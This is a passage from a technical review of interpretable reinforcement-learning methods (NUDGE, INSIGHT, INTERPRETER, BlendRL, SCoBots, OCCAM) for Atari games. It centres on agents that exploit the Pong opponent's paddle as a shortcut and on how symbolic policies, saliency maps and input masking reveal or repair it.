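Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction*, presented NUDGE, whose policies are sets of rules in first-order logic. A rule in this language can refer to any object of a given type instead of to one particular object. The conditions use predicates, which are properties or relations such as "close by" or "has a key". Here are two rules that NUDGE learned for GetOut, a simple platform game that the researchers adapted for their experiments, slightly rewritten for readability:

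```
0.574  jump      if  close_by(agent, enemy)
0.291  go right  if  not has_key(agent)
                 and on_left(agent, key)
```

The number in front of each rule is its weight. Conditions are not simply true or false but have values between 0 and 1. If the enemy is close enough for "close by" to be worth 0.9, the first rule contributes 0.574 × 0.9, or about 0.52, to the case for jumping. Several rules can support the same action. NUDGE combines their values $v_1, \dots, v_n$ with a smooth version of the maximum,

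$$\text{value}(a) = \gamma \log \sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp(v_i/\gamma),$$

where $\gamma$ sets the amount of smoothing, and then converts the values of all actions into probabilities. Every step is differentiable, so small changes in the weights lead to small changes in behaviour and the agent can learn them by gradient descent.

Finding the rules is harder than weighting them, because the number of possible rules explodes as objects and relations multiply. NUDGE therefore uses a trained neural agent as a guide. It starts from very general rules, adds one condition at a time, and scores each new rule $R$ by how well it agrees with the neural policy over a set of game states:

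$$\text{score}(R) = \frac{1}{N(R)} \sum_{s} \pi_{\text{neural}}(s) \cdot \pi_R(s).$$

The product is large when both policies give high probability to the same action. $N(R)$ measures how often the rule's conditions hold, which stops very general rules from scoring well just because they apply everywhere. The search keeps the best rules and refines them. Training then adjusts their weights to maximise reward, so the final policy can differ from that of the neural agent that guided the search.

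The Atari evidence for NUDGE is limited. Delfosse and colleagues tested it on two games, Asterix and Freeway, using objects from OCAtari and candidate rules from an expert. NUDGE scored 6,259 in Asterix, above the published DQN score, and 21.4 in Freeway, which they considered similar to DQN's score. They did not test it on altered Atari games.

They did test altered versions of their own games, giving every agent object descriptions as input. With five enemies instead of one in GetOut, NUDGE scored 3.6 and a PPO network scored −20.9. When the chests' colours were changed in Loot, a game about keys and chests, NUDGE scored 5.6, about the same as before, while PPO scored 0.8. PPO was close to random play in both cases. The shared object descriptions make this closer to a fair comparison than the earlier studies. But only NUDGE also received ready-made relations such as "close by" and "on the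 left", so its advantage could come from these relations as well as from the rules.

In a third test, players had to avoid fish of a certain colour instead of larger fish. NUDGE scored 3.3 and PPO −0.4, but the researchers had first replaced "is bigger" with "same colour" in NUDGE's rules. The result shows that people can easily adapt a readable policy, but it isn't evidence that the learned policy generalised.

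Reading the rules also takes more care than the short examples suggest. When the researchers kept NUDGE's rules for Loot but set every weight to 1, the score fell from 5.7 to 0.5, no better than random play. Much of the strategy is therefore in the weights. The descriptive names that the researchers added to the actions can also mislead. One published rule for the fish game is named "up to eat", but it applies when the other fish is bigger than the agent, and the agent should dodge bigger fish.

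### Formulas learned together with the objects

INSIGHT, introduced in *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations* (2024), identifies objects from pixels. Luo, Zhang and colleagues first recorded about 10,000 frames of each game and labeled them with two existing vision models, one to outline the objects and one to track them from frame to frame. They then trained a small convolutional network to predict from the image which objects were present and their positions and sizes. It takes 2 milliseconds per state, while a comparable agent built on SPACE takes 50 and one built on a slot-attention model takes 40.

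INSIGHT then trains two policies at once. A neural policy plays the game and learns by PPO from the perception network's internal features. A second policy receives only the predicted coordinates and learns to imitate the first. This second policy consists of formulas built from addition, multiplication, squares, cubes and constants, and a penalty keeps them short by pushing most of their coefficients towards zero. The formulas give each action a score, and the scores determine the action probabilities. The perception network also keeps learning from the reward and becomes more accurate for the objects that the formulas use.

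Luo and colleagues compared INSIGHT with NUDGE and two neural agents, one that learned from the image alone and one that received the predicted coordinates. They trained their own agents for 10 million steps with three random seeds.

| Game | INSIGHT | Network on image | Network on coordinates | NUDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.9 | 20.4 | 19.8 | −7.2 |
| Beam Rider | 3,828 | 3,868 | 1,614 | |
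| Enduro | 844 | 677 | 934 | 2.4 |
| Q*bert | 16,979 | 17,879 | 13,269 | |
| Space Invaders | 1,233 | 1,185 | 718 | 80 |
| Seaquest | 2,666 | 1,805 | 1,411 | 0 |
| Breakout | 410 | 260 | 357 | 3.4 |
| Freeway | 32.7 | 28.7 | 32.4 | 21.4 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 3,043 | 2,737 | 2,257 | |

INSIGHT's formulas beat the neural network that takes coordinates as input in eight of the nine games. A likely reason is that the formulas had a teacher that explored the game with richer features. The formulas' form is unlikely to be the reason, because both policies receive the same kind of input and a neural network can express far more than a short formula.

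Its policy for Pong won almost every point, and it used the shortcut. In one learned formula, the opponent's vertical position has a coefficient of −0.13 in the score for doing nothing:

$$\text{score(do nothing)} = \dots - 0.13\, y_{\text{opponent}} + \dots$$

The coefficients of the ball's coordinates were so small that the accompanying explanation left them out. Luo and colleagues produced such explanations by giving the language model GPT-4 the formulas, the coordinates and the sensitivity of each decision to each coordinate. For one decision, GPT-4 reported that the opponent's paddle mattered more than the ball, and the researchers concluded that the agent was exploiting the opponent's fixed behaviour. The same explanation got the movement of the agent's own paddle wrong. The main experiments used only the original Atari games, so they did not measure how much this policy's score would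 drop against a lazy opponent.

The variable names in the formulas are less reliable than they look. The average error of the predicted coordinates was about 1% of the screen in Pong but 16% in Freeway, where INSIGHT still scored 32.7. The value of a variable named after a car's position may be far from the car's actual position. Because the reward also shapes the perception network, such a variable could in principle carry other information that helps the policy, and a person reading the formula would not notice.

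### Programs that people can edit

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) present INTERPRETER, which turns a trained neural agent into a short Python program, in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*. They took the objects from OCAtari and first removed every coordinate that never changes, such as the paddles' horizontal positions in Pong. In Seaquest, this reduced the object data from 172 numbers to 54.

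The neural agent then plays, and a standard algorithm fits a decision tree to its choices. Next, the tree plays, and the neural agent supplies the action it would have taken in each situation. The tree makes mistakes that the neural agent would not, so this step covers situations that never arose in the neural agent's own games. INTERPRETER adds these examples to the data, fits a new tree and repeats the cycle ten times, with 10,000 steps each time. It keeps the tree with the best score and rewrites it as nested if-else statements.

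An ordinary decision tree compares one number with a threshold, for example whether the ball is above height 80. INTERPRETER can also test the difference between two numbers, such as the ball's height minus the paddle's height. No tree came close to its teacher on the Atari games without these differences, however many tests it contained. With them, programs of 64 nodes matched or beat their teachers on six of eight games, and 16 nodes were enough in Asterix, Pong and Space Invaders. Tennis was too complicated for one tree, so the researchers trained a separate program for each side of the net and joined the two with one more test, which improved the score.

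Seaquest gives the shortest example of an edit. The game pays for shooting enemies but not for picking up divers, so the agents left the divers they had collected under water. Kohler and colleagues put one line at the top of the program:

```
if diver_0.x > 0: return "UP"
```

The share of games in which the agent saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%. This corrected a mismatch between the reward and the game's stated goal, which is a different problem from a shortcut.

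The edit in Pong removed a shortcut. The opponent's height and the ball's height are 99.9% correlated in the original game, so a tree can imitate its teacher almost equally well by testing either. One of the program's six tests used the opponent's height, and the researchers replaced "Enemy.y" with "Ball.y" in that test. Without further training, the edited program played the original game as well as before and kept its score against the lazy opponent. SCoBots, agents from earlier in 2024, had needed retraining with the opponent hidden.

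This is the best case for readable policies among these systems, because the researchers could locate the shortcut, change one variable and test the result on an altered game. They also already knew what to look for. In a survey by Kohler and colleagues, 19 machine learning practitioners rated INTERPRETER's Pong policy as easier to interpret and trust than those of NUDGE, INSIGHT and SCoBots. The survey did not test whether they could find an unfamiliar shortcut in a longer program.

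### Mixing rules with a neural network

Some skills are easy to state as rules and others are not. In Kangaroo, "if you are on a ladder, climb" is a sensible rule, but it is tedious to write down exactly when to duck under a coconut. Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *BlendRL*, therefore combined the two kinds of policy:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \beta(s)\,\pi_{\text{neural}}(a \mid s) + \big(1 - \beta(s)\big)\,\pi_{\text{logic}}(a \mid s).$$

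The neural policy receives the screen image, and the logic policy, which resembles NUDGE, receives objects from the game's memory. The weight $\beta(s)$ depends on the situation and can follow rules, for instance giving control to the network when an enemy is near and to the logic policy when nothing is around. A language model proposes the rules, and training adjusts their weights together with the network. Shindo and colleagues reported that the combination outscored purely neural and purely logical agents on Atari games and was robust to changes in the games.

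The rules of such an agent explain only part of its behaviour. The network can still learn any shortcut visible on the screen, and editing a rule cannot remove it. If the agent scores well on an altered game, a further test, such as fixing $\beta$ at 0 or 1, is also needed to show which half of the policy produced the score.

### Whose knowledge is it?

The main objection to these systems is that people put the answer into the input when they choose the objects, their properties and relations such as "close by". Luo and colleagues point out that earlier systems relied on true object positions or human-made building blocks, and Kohler and colleagues criticise NUDGE and SCoBots for needing carefully designed building blocks.

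The NUDGE scores in the table above show how much can depend on this. Luo and colleagues had no rule templates for most games, so they adapted the Asterix template to each new game's actions. NUDGE then scored 0 in Seaquest and 80 in Space Invaders, where random play without shields scored 109 in the HackAtari experiments. These scores show that the learning method could not make up for unsuitable predicates, but they are not a fair measure of what NUDGE could do with suitable ones.

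In the NUDGE paper, Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a language expressive enough to approximate the neural policy, and suggest that future systems could invent predicates. They also see an advantage in being able to add background knowledge in a few lines. This is useful to someone who knows the game and wants a working agent, but it doesn't help establish whether the symbolic form prevents shortcuts, because the added knowledge could explain the result.

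Luo and colleagues reduce the manual work by learning positions from pixels, although their vision models already contain a notion of what an object is. Kohler and colleagues let the tree choose among all differences between pairs of coordinates and describe their method as working "without human priors". This is true of the step from the neural agent to the program, but not of the OCAtari list. They acknowledge that if the list leaves out the oxygen level in Seaquest, no program can act on it. Restricting relations to differences is also a design choice, and the tree's success on Atari depended on it.

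BlendRL has a language model write the rules. This saves labour, but the language model was trained on a great deal of text about Atari games, so the knowledge still comes indirectly from people. Kohler and colleagues raise a similar concern about INSIGHT's explanations, which may reflect information about a game from the language model's training more than what the formulas do. From 2025, researchers also tried to automate the choice of relations.

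Results in Pong suggest that the objection is right about shortcuts in particular. INSIGHT and INTERPRETER both kept the opponent's paddle among the available objects, and both learned policies that used it, so naming the paddle did not prevent the shortcut. Both policies may have picked up this reliance from a neural teacher, and a rule learner without one might choose the ball instead. But it would have little reason to, because the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle are 99.9% correlated in the training game.

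## Pong agents that follow the opponent's paddle (2024)

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) read the decision tree of an agent that played Pong well and found that it positioned its paddle by the height of the opponent's paddle. When they made the opponent invisible, the agent did no better than random play, although the ball was still visible. Pixel agents failed in the same way. This discovery let Kohler and colleagues repair their Pong program later that year by changing one variable. The case for symbolic policies rests largely on the discovery, because neither the pixel agents' high scores nor the usual pictures of what they responded to had revealed the problem.

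### Why the opponent is a good cue

In Pong, the agent moves the right paddle up and down, and the game makes the left paddle follow the ball's height with a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues let a random agent play for 100,000 frames, recorded the heights of the ball and the left paddle every ten frames, and found a correlation of 99.6%. An agent can therefore estimate the ball's height from the left paddle, without looking at the ball.

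Let $b$ be the ball's height and $o$ the opponent's. Suppose a policy aims the centre of its paddle at

$$p = w\,b + (1-w)\,o, \qquad 0 \le w \le 1 .$$

With $w = 1$ it follows only the ball, and with $w = 0$ only the opponent. It misses the ball's height by

$$p - b = (1-w)(o-b).$$

In the training game $o - b$ is close to zero, so this error is close to zero for every $w$. The paddle is 16 pixels tall, so it extends about 8 pixels on either side of its centre. In the following invented example, the ball arrives at height 120. The opponent is at 118 in the ordinary game, but in the altered game it has stopped at 60.

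| Weight on the ball | Aim, ordinary game | Aim, opponent stopped | Result, opponent stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 120 | returns the ball |
| 0.5 | 119 | 90 | misses by 30 pixels |
| 0 | 118 | 60 | misses by 60 pixels |

All three policies return the ball in the ordinary game and earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor any of them. Once the opponent has stopped, a policy that puts weight $w$ on the ball aims $(1-w) \times 60$ pixels off. It must aim within 8 pixels to return the ball, so $w$ must be at least 0.87. A policy with a weight of 0.8 aims 12 pixels off and misses.

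The measured correlation of $r = 0.996$ is consistent with this. Predicting the ball's height from the opponent's leaves a typical error of $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, or about 9%, of the standard deviation of the ball's height. If the ball's heights are spread evenly over 156 pixels, that is about 4 pixels, well within the paddle's reach. *Learning Rules from Rewards* (2022), a paper on learning relational rules, reports a much lower correlation for Pong, 0.84 over ten random games, which would mean a typical error of about 24 pixels and a poor cue. The two groups may have treated frames without a visible ball differently. Neither figure isolates the moments when the ball is flying towards the agent, which are the ones that matter for its play.

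The opponent may even be the better guide. The ball can flicker on the screen, and Delfosse and colleagues suggest that this is why their agent preferred the paddle. Suppose the agent's reading of the ball has a random error with standard deviation $\sigma_b$, and the height it infers from the opponent has an independent error $\sigma_o$. The weight that minimises the average squared error is then

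$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_o^2}{\sigma_o^2 + \sigma_b^2}.$$

With $\sigma_o = 4$ and an assumed $\sigma_b = 8$, the best weight on the ball is only 0.2. Under these conditions, training would favour the shortcut over the intended rule, and more training would not change that.

### Earlier suspicions

Delfosse and colleagues call the problem "previously unknown", which is only partly right. *Learning Rules from Rewards* had already noted that the opponent follows the ball, but treated this as a nuisance. An opponent that rarely misses makes points scarce for a beginner, so the paper added a small reward for every time step the game lasted.

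*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) came closer. Its researchers trained a small network in their own version of Pong against scripted opponents. One opponent always tracked the ball. Another tracked it only while it was approaching, and moved up or down at random while the ball flew towards the agent, which is when the agent would need the opponent's paddle as a cue. The agent never scored above 15 points against the second opponent in 10,000 training iterations, which surprised the researchers. They suggested that agents trained against the constant tracker use its paddle as an extra cue to the ball's position and generalise poorly.

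The suspicion had already been published three years earlier, about a custom game. In 2024, Delfosse and colleagues added evidence from Atari Pong and a policy that a person could read to see which cue it used.

### Hidden Enemy and Lazy Enemy

Two variations of Pong test for this shortcut. In Hidden Enemy, called NoEnemy in the SCoBots paper, the opponent plays as usual but the agent cannot see it. In Lazy Enemy, the HackAtari variation by Delfosse and colleagues, the opponent stays visible but freezes while the ball travels towards the agent. Lazy Enemy has become a standard test, and *JAXtari* (2026), a high-speed version of the Arcade Learning Environment, includes it with the same definition, along with a version in which the opponent moves randomly.

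Hidden Enemy removes the cue, but it also shows a pixel agent a screen it has never seen. A policy that uses the opponent sensibly, for example to aim shots away from it, might also play worse when the opponent is hidden.

For an agent with an object list, the experimenter also has to remove the opponent from the list, because the memory still contains its position. Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024) explain in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* that the SCoBots software sets every relation with a missing object to zero. A vertical distance of zero between the paddles normally means that they are level, so this input would not prompt a policy that follows the opponent to move.

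The Lazy Enemy variant keeps the screen familiar but makes the opponent's movement a misleading cue. When agents fail there, as the HackAtari pixel agents did, the failure is therefore more direct evidence that they relied on that movement.

### From objects to a decision tree

SCoBots is short for Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents. A concept bottleneck is a layer of human-readable quantities through which all information must pass before the system makes its choice. Researchers had used such layers mainly to classify images. The model first predicts properties such as an object's colour and shape, and then predicts the label from these properties alone. In a game, the relations between objects matter as well, so Delfosse and colleagues put two bottlenecks in a row:

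$$\text{screen} \;\rightarrow\; \text{object properties} \;\rightarrow\; \text{relations} \;\rightarrow\; \text{action}.$$

The object properties, including each object's previous position, come from OCAtari. A fixed set of functions then computes relations from them, such as the distance between two objects along each axis, an object's velocity, or the point where its path will pass another object. If the ball is at height 120, the opponent at 118 and the agent's paddle at 100, the agent receives vertical distances of 20 to the ball and 18 to the opponent. It can also receive the original properties when a relation alone is not enough.

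A neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units learns to choose actions from these numbers, training with PPO for 20 million frames. At this stage the policy is not readable, although its input is.

The last step, distillation, turns the network into a decision tree. Each unit in the network passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, so it is either on or off. Because checking which units are on is a series of yes-or-no tests, the network is equivalent to some decision tree. An exact tree could be enormous, so the researchers instead used a rule-extraction method to imitate the network's choices.

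One path in the resulting Skiing tree steers right when the left-hand flag is more than 15 pixels away horizontally, which is sensible. In Pong, the researchers found a path that moves the paddle up because of its vertical distance to the opponent. The Pong tree on Delfosse and colleagues' conference poster also tests the distance to the ball several times. The tree therefore raised the suspicion that the agent relied on the opponent, but only the test with the invisible opponent showed how heavily it did.

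### Removing the opponent

A person can prune a SCoBots agent by deleting objects, properties, relations or actions before training. Delfosse and colleagues call an agent "guided" if it trained with a pruned set of concepts and, in some games, extra rewards. They trained each kind of agent three times and averaged the results of 60 test episodes. The table shows results for six of their nine games.

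| Game | Pixel PPO | SCoBots, unguided | SCoBots, guided | Random | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 | −20.7 | 14.6 |
| Kangaroo | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 | 52 | 3,035 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 | −17,098 | −4,336 |
| Boxing | 90.3 | 97.1 | 69.0 | 0.1 | 4.3 |
| Seaquest | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 | 68 | 20,182 |
| Asterix | 2,127 | 5,080 | 5,043 | 210 | 8,503 |

In ordinary Pong, pruning the opponent from the SCoBots' inputs barely changed their human-normalised score, which went from 1.07 to 1.08. When the opponent was hidden, pixel agents and unpruned SCoBots dropped to the level of random play, but the pruned SCoBots could still play.

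The failure of the unpruned SCoBots is the most important result for the dispute about symbols. These agents had the ball's position, a name for every object and the exact distance from ball to paddle, and they still learned the shortcut. The symbols made the fault visible, and a person then removed it. The network had learned the shortcut before the tree existed, so the tree could only copy it. The result is strong evidence that symbolic input is not enough to prevent shortcuts, but it provides little evidence about methods that search for rules directly.

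The pruned agent never receives the opponent's position, so its input is the same whether the opponent is visible or hidden, and hiding the opponent could hardly lower its score. However, its score of 17.5 shows that an agent can win at Pong without seeing the opponent, which was not guaranteed. According to Delfosse and colleagues, the agent wins with steep shots that the opponent has trouble reaching.

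The pruned version also left out colours, orientation and several relations. These other deletions are unlikely to explain the result with the hidden opponent, but they illustrate a drawback of pruning, which is that someone has to judge what a game requires. In Boxing, pruning removed the objects' previous positions and speeds, among other things, and the score fell from 97.1 to 69.0. But pruning shortened training for Pong from 7 hours and 41 minutes to 5 hours and 42 minutes.

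In their appendix, Delfosse and colleagues report another fix, which adds a reward for keeping the paddle close to the ball's height. They added it mainly because points in Pong are so rare that a random agent needs about 2,230 steps to see one, but they observed that agents trained with it did not rely on the opponent. The worked example suggests why. Returning the ball brings the same reward whether the paddle's centre is 0 or 2 pixels off, while a reward for closeness is higher at 0 and so favours a higher weight on the ball. This fix doesn't require a symbolic policy, since a program could read the ball's position from memory and give a pixel agent the same reward. However, Delfosse and colleagues give no scores on altered games for it, so the evidence is weaker than for pruning.

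### Skiing and Kangaroo

The other two repairs dealt with faulty or delayed rewards rather than shortcuts. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor to free her child. Punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more reward, so agents stay there. To guide agents to the child, the researchers added a reward for moving up and for moving left or right, depending on the floor. The guided agents completed the level every time, whereas the pixel agents and the unguided SCoBots did not complete it.

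In Skiing, the agent loses points for every second and learns only at the end how many pairs of flags it has passed. The researchers first added a reward based on the horizontal distance to the next two flags, and the agent learned to stop between them. It skied down the slope properly only after they also rewarded speed. The researchers could read every quantity in the reward they had written, but they still did not foresee that the agent would stop.

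Delfosse and colleagues write that the guided agents reached human scores in Skiing, but their score of −6,530 is 0.83 when human-normalised, below the human level of 1. The unguided SCoBots and the pixel agents have exactly the same average and spread in that game. Either both kinds of agent learned the same few behaviours or someone copied a result into the wrong column.

We can learn little about symbolic policies from either repair, because the researchers did not give the extra rewards to a pixel agent. They also trained the pixel agents with unfavourable settings. In an older version of the games, where the researchers limited the size of each reward, their pixel PPO agents scored 13,297 in Kangaroo and 10,433 in Asterix, far more than any SCoBots agent in the table. The claim that SCoBots perform at least as well as pixel agents therefore holds for the newer settings and may not hold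 in general.

### What the SCoBots authors claim

Delfosse and colleagues write that SCoBots "enabled" them to identify and resolve the problem in Pong, and that such agents "allow" people to inspect and revise them. They stress the importance of models that people can understand at the level of concepts, but they do not write that an agent needs symbols to avoid the shortcut.

Delfosse and colleagues make a stronger claim on their poster, which states that agents "must utilize human understandable concepts". In the slides for the conference talk, Stammer and Kersting, two of the paper's authors, use nearly the same sentence with "must rely on". A poster has to be short, and "must" could be a recommendation for people who want to check their agents. If it is a claim about what prevents shortcuts, the experiments do not support it. They show that the tested pixel agents took the shortcut,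 and that SCoBots took it too unless someone intervened. Testing whether such concepts are necessary would require a pixel agent whose input or reward had been repaired without symbols.

Delfosse and colleagues also describe the fault as goal misalignment, meaning that the agent pursues a side goal that happened to match the real one during training. They compare it with CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. When researchers moved the coin, agents ran past it to the end, still playing competently but towards the wrong goal. The Pong agent, however, can no longer return the ball when its opponent is hidden, so it seems more accurate to say that it relied on the wrong cue.

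### Why importance maps missed it

An importance map, or saliency map, colours each part of an image by how strongly it affects a network's output. One way to compute the map is to alter a patch of the image and measure how the output changes. Another is to calculate how sensitive the output is to each pixel.

Delfosse and colleagues made such maps for PPO and DQN agents in Pong. These agents could not return the ball once the opponent was hidden. The maps highlighted both paddles and the ball, which is also what one would expect from an agent that watches the ball to hit it and the opponent only to aim past it.

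In the worked example's formula, the policy's aim moves by $w$ pixels when the ball moves by one pixel, and by $1 - w$ pixels when the opponent does. At $w = 0.5$, a map based on this sensitivity would show the ball and the opponent as equally important. It might show the same for the sensible strategy, because the map shows where the information comes from but not how the policy uses it.

The researchers conclude that such maps may be both unfaithful to the network and too coarse. Their evidence better supports the claim that the maps are too coarse. The maps correctly highlighted the opponent as important, but people came up with an innocent reason for it. The tree made it harder to come up with one, because it connected the distance between the paddles directly to the action "up".

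### Tracking attention during training

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) made saliency maps more informative by measuring them and combining them with experiments. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they followed what agents responded to throughout training. "Attention" here means an object's share of the saliency, and the agents have no special attention mechanism.

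Their main method starts from the network's output and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, so that the total stays the same. Let $R_k(x)$ be the contribution of neuron $k$ in the last hidden layer to the output for image $x$, and $R^{(k)}_j(x)$ the contribution of object $j$'s pixels to that neuron. The object's attention is the average over a fixed set of images $X$:

$$h(j) = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \sum_{k \in S} R_k(x)\, R^{(k)}_j(x).$$

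The set $S$ contains the neurons that together account for 90% of the output. The images stay the same throughout training, so a change in $h(j)$ must come from the network. A single map can look convincing only because the method favours large or bright objects, and keeping the images fixed reduces that risk.

Beylier and colleagues trained ten agents with each of four algorithms: PPO, DQN, a DQN variant called QR-DQN, and A2C, a close relative of A3C. In Breakout, DQN and QR-DQN ended with about 60% of their attention on the bricks, while PPO and A2C had about 20%. When the researchers changed the bricks' colour, DQN and QR-DQN lost nearly all their reward, while PPO and A2C lost almost none. Changing the colour of the score display or the wall, which got little of the agents' attention, had no measurable effect.

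This result links attention to robustness. QR-DQN's ordinary Breakout score was about as high as those of PPO and A2C, so score alone would not have revealed its weakness. But the four algorithms also differ in many settings, so the experiment cannot show what caused the attention to the bricks. Beylier and colleagues attribute it partly to the store of past experiences that DQN and QR-DQN learn from.

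The researchers tested the link in a Pong game of their own, not in Atari Pong. They added a second ball that earned nothing. Agents still paid some attention to it, and in a test where they could reach only one ball, they sometimes chose the worthless one. Across the versions of this game, agents mostly went for the ball they paid more attention to, even when the researchers swapped the colours.

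In Pong, this method could have shown a large share of attention on the opponent, but so could a single map. To find the shortcut, someone would still have had to suspect the opponent and change its behaviour. Beylier and colleagues build such tests into their method for this reason, and cite an earlier review by Atrey and colleagues, which found that researchers had experimentally verified only 7% of interpretability claims. The method also requires a person to label the objects in the test images. The agent needs no labels, so researchers can use named objects to diagnose a policy that doesn't use them.

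### SCoBots trained from pixels

In the original experiments, SCoBots received nearly perfect object positions from the game's memory, while the pixel agents had to learn to interpret images. Grandien and colleagues considered this comparison unfair and built a version of SCoBots that finds the objects in the image.

The object extractor is SPACE with two additions to its training. One uses movement between frames to show the model where objects are, which helps with small objects such as the ball. The other trains the model to represent an object similarly from one frame to the next. A clustering algorithm then sorts the objects into types and needs a few labelled examples to name them. A tracker matches the objects between frames. The rest follows the SCoBots design, except that the final policy is a set of if-then rules instead of a tree.

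The extractor worked well in Boxing and slightly less well in Pong, where it often missed the ball. In Skiing it labeled many trees as the player. Grandien and colleagues trained agents only for Pong and Boxing, because the long-delayed reward in Skiing requires additional techniques. The scores below are for networks with two hidden layers and for the rules extracted from them. The "pruned" agents use the same selection of concepts as in the original SCoBots, so in Pong they receive no information about the opponent.

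| Objects and policy | Pong, all concepts | Pong, pruned | Boxing, all concepts | Boxing, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From memory, network | 17.4 | 19.0 | 93.0 | 78.8 |
| From pixels, network | 16.8 | 16.8 | 65.0 | 39.8 |
| From memory, rules | 4.8 | 15.0 | 91.2 | 67.2 |
| From pixels, rules | −7.6 | 14.4 | 51.8 | 37.8 |

Imperfect object extraction lowered the networks' scores by about 1 to 2 points in Pong and 28 to 39 points in Boxing. The drop in Pong was larger for a smaller network with one hidden layer and pruned concepts, which scored 14.6 with objects from memory and −1.0 with objects from pixels. Turning the network into rules also reduced the Pong score, by 12.6 points with all concepts, even when the objects came from memory. All these figures come from a single training run per agent and five test episodes, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

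Missed balls could also make an agent rely more on the shortcut. In the earlier formula, a less reliable reading of the ball raises $\sigma_b$, which lowers the best weight on the ball. An agent that still has the opponent in its object list could use it to fill the gaps. This is a conjecture, because Grandien and colleagues tested their agents only on the original games.

The pruned Pong agent with rules scored 14.4, not far below the pixel agent's 16.4, without perfect object information or a view of the opponent. But its rules were hard to read. Grandien and colleagues report that there were many rules with long conditions, and that several rules with different actions could apply to the same situation, in which case the agent follows the one with the highest confidence. To find a shortcut in such a policy, a person would have to work out which rule the agent follows in each situation,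 which is much harder than spotting the opponent on one path of a tree.

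## Hiding the background without naming the objects (April 2025)

SCoBots avoided the Pong shortcut only after a person deleted the opponent from their inputs. In April 2025, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues tested a fix that keeps the opponent visible. Their method, OCCAM (Object-Centric Attention via Masking), blacks out everything outside the objects' bounding boxes and gives the resulting image to an ordinary neural network. Against the lazy opponent, which stands still while the ball moves towards the agent, the best OCCAM agent won by 20 points. A pixel agent lost narrowly, and a network given a list of objects lost 21 to 0. The researchers concluded that this kind of abstraction can help agents generalise "without requiring explicit symbolic representations or domain-specific object extraction pipelines".

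### Four ways to mask a screen

OCCAM comes in four versions. Let $I(x,y)$ be the brightness of the screen at a pixel, $B_c$ the area covered by the bounding boxes of all objects of type $c$, and $B$ the area covered by all boxes together. A square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The four inputs are then

$$\text{object mask} = I(x,y)\,[(x,y)\in B], \qquad \text{binary mask} = [(x,y)\in B],$$

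$$\text{class mask} = g_c\,[(x,y)\in B_c], \qquad \text{plane}_c = [(x,y)\in B_c],$$

where $g_c$ is a fixed shade for each type of object. In Pong, an object mask shows the two paddles and the ball as the console drew them, on a black screen. A binary mask shows three white rectangles, and a class mask shows them in three different shades. Planes split the picture into three, one for each type of object.

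| Input | Position and size | Appearance | Type of object | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen image | yes | yes | only through appearance | yes |
| Object mask | yes | yes | only through appearance | no |
| Binary mask | yes | no | no | no |
| Class mask | yes | no | yes, as a shade | no |
| Planes | yes | no | yes, as a separate picture | no |
| Object list | yes, as numbers | no | yes, by place in the list | no |

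Only object masks and binary masks hide the background without labelling each object's type. Binary masks can lose useful information, such as the colour that shows whether a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man is dangerous or edible. Planes keep the types separate and still work if two boxes overlap, but they are bulky. A game with seven object types and four stacked frames needs 28 pictures for each decision.

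Planes are also the oldest of the four ideas. *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) added one such channel per object type to the colour image, and Davidson and Lake used them in Frostbite. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues later compared all four versions on altered games.

### The experiment

The researchers trained PPO agents with six kinds of input: the usual stack of grey images, the four masks, and an object list. They used 12 games, including Pong, Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man and Skiing. Each agent trained for 40 million frames on the unaltered game, with three random seeds per input and game. OCAtari supplied the bounding boxes from the console's memory, and HackAtari supplied the variations, including the lazy and the hidden opponent in Pong. Each trained agent then played ten games of every version without further training.

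The pixel agent and the mask agents used the same kind of convolutional network and received four frames at a time. The object-list agent used an ordinary multilayer network and received two frames. It trained in under two hours, while most of the image-based agents took two to four hours and the planes agent took six to ten.

Skiing's reward comes after a long delay, so the researchers trained with a substitute reward that penalises turning away from a fixed orientation, rewards speed and adds a large bonus whenever the score counter changes. They still tested with the original reward. The pixel agent scored higher than both the guided SCoBots and the human reference in the SCoBots experiments. The comparison isn't fair, because the two groups wrote different rewards and trained for different lengths of time. But the result shows that a pixel agent can also learn to ski once someone repairs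 the reward, which the SCoBots experiments hadn't established.

### Against the lazy opponent

All six kinds of agent won ordinary Pong 21 to 0. The table gives their interquartile means, with 95% bootstrap intervals for the lazy opponent. The last two columns come from a second round of tests with sticky actions, which randomly repeat an agent's previous action.

| Input | Ordinary | Lazy opponent | Ordinary, sticky | Lazy opponent, sticky |
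|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen image | 21.00 | −4.38 (−11 to 0) | 16.88 | −7.06 (−10 to −4) |
| Object masks | 21.00 | 20.00 (20 to 20) | 18.25 | 12.06 (10 to 15) |
| Binary masks | 21.00 | 11.25 (−2 to 20) | 19.00 | 11.56 (5 to 16) |
| Class masks | 21.00 | 8.25 (3 to 14) | 19.25 | 2.62 (−4 to 9) |
| Planes | 21.00 | 12.44 (−1 to 20) | 19.31 | 16.88 (16 to 18) |
| Object list | 21.00 | −21.00 (−21 to −21) | 18.75 | −19.25 (−21 to −16) |

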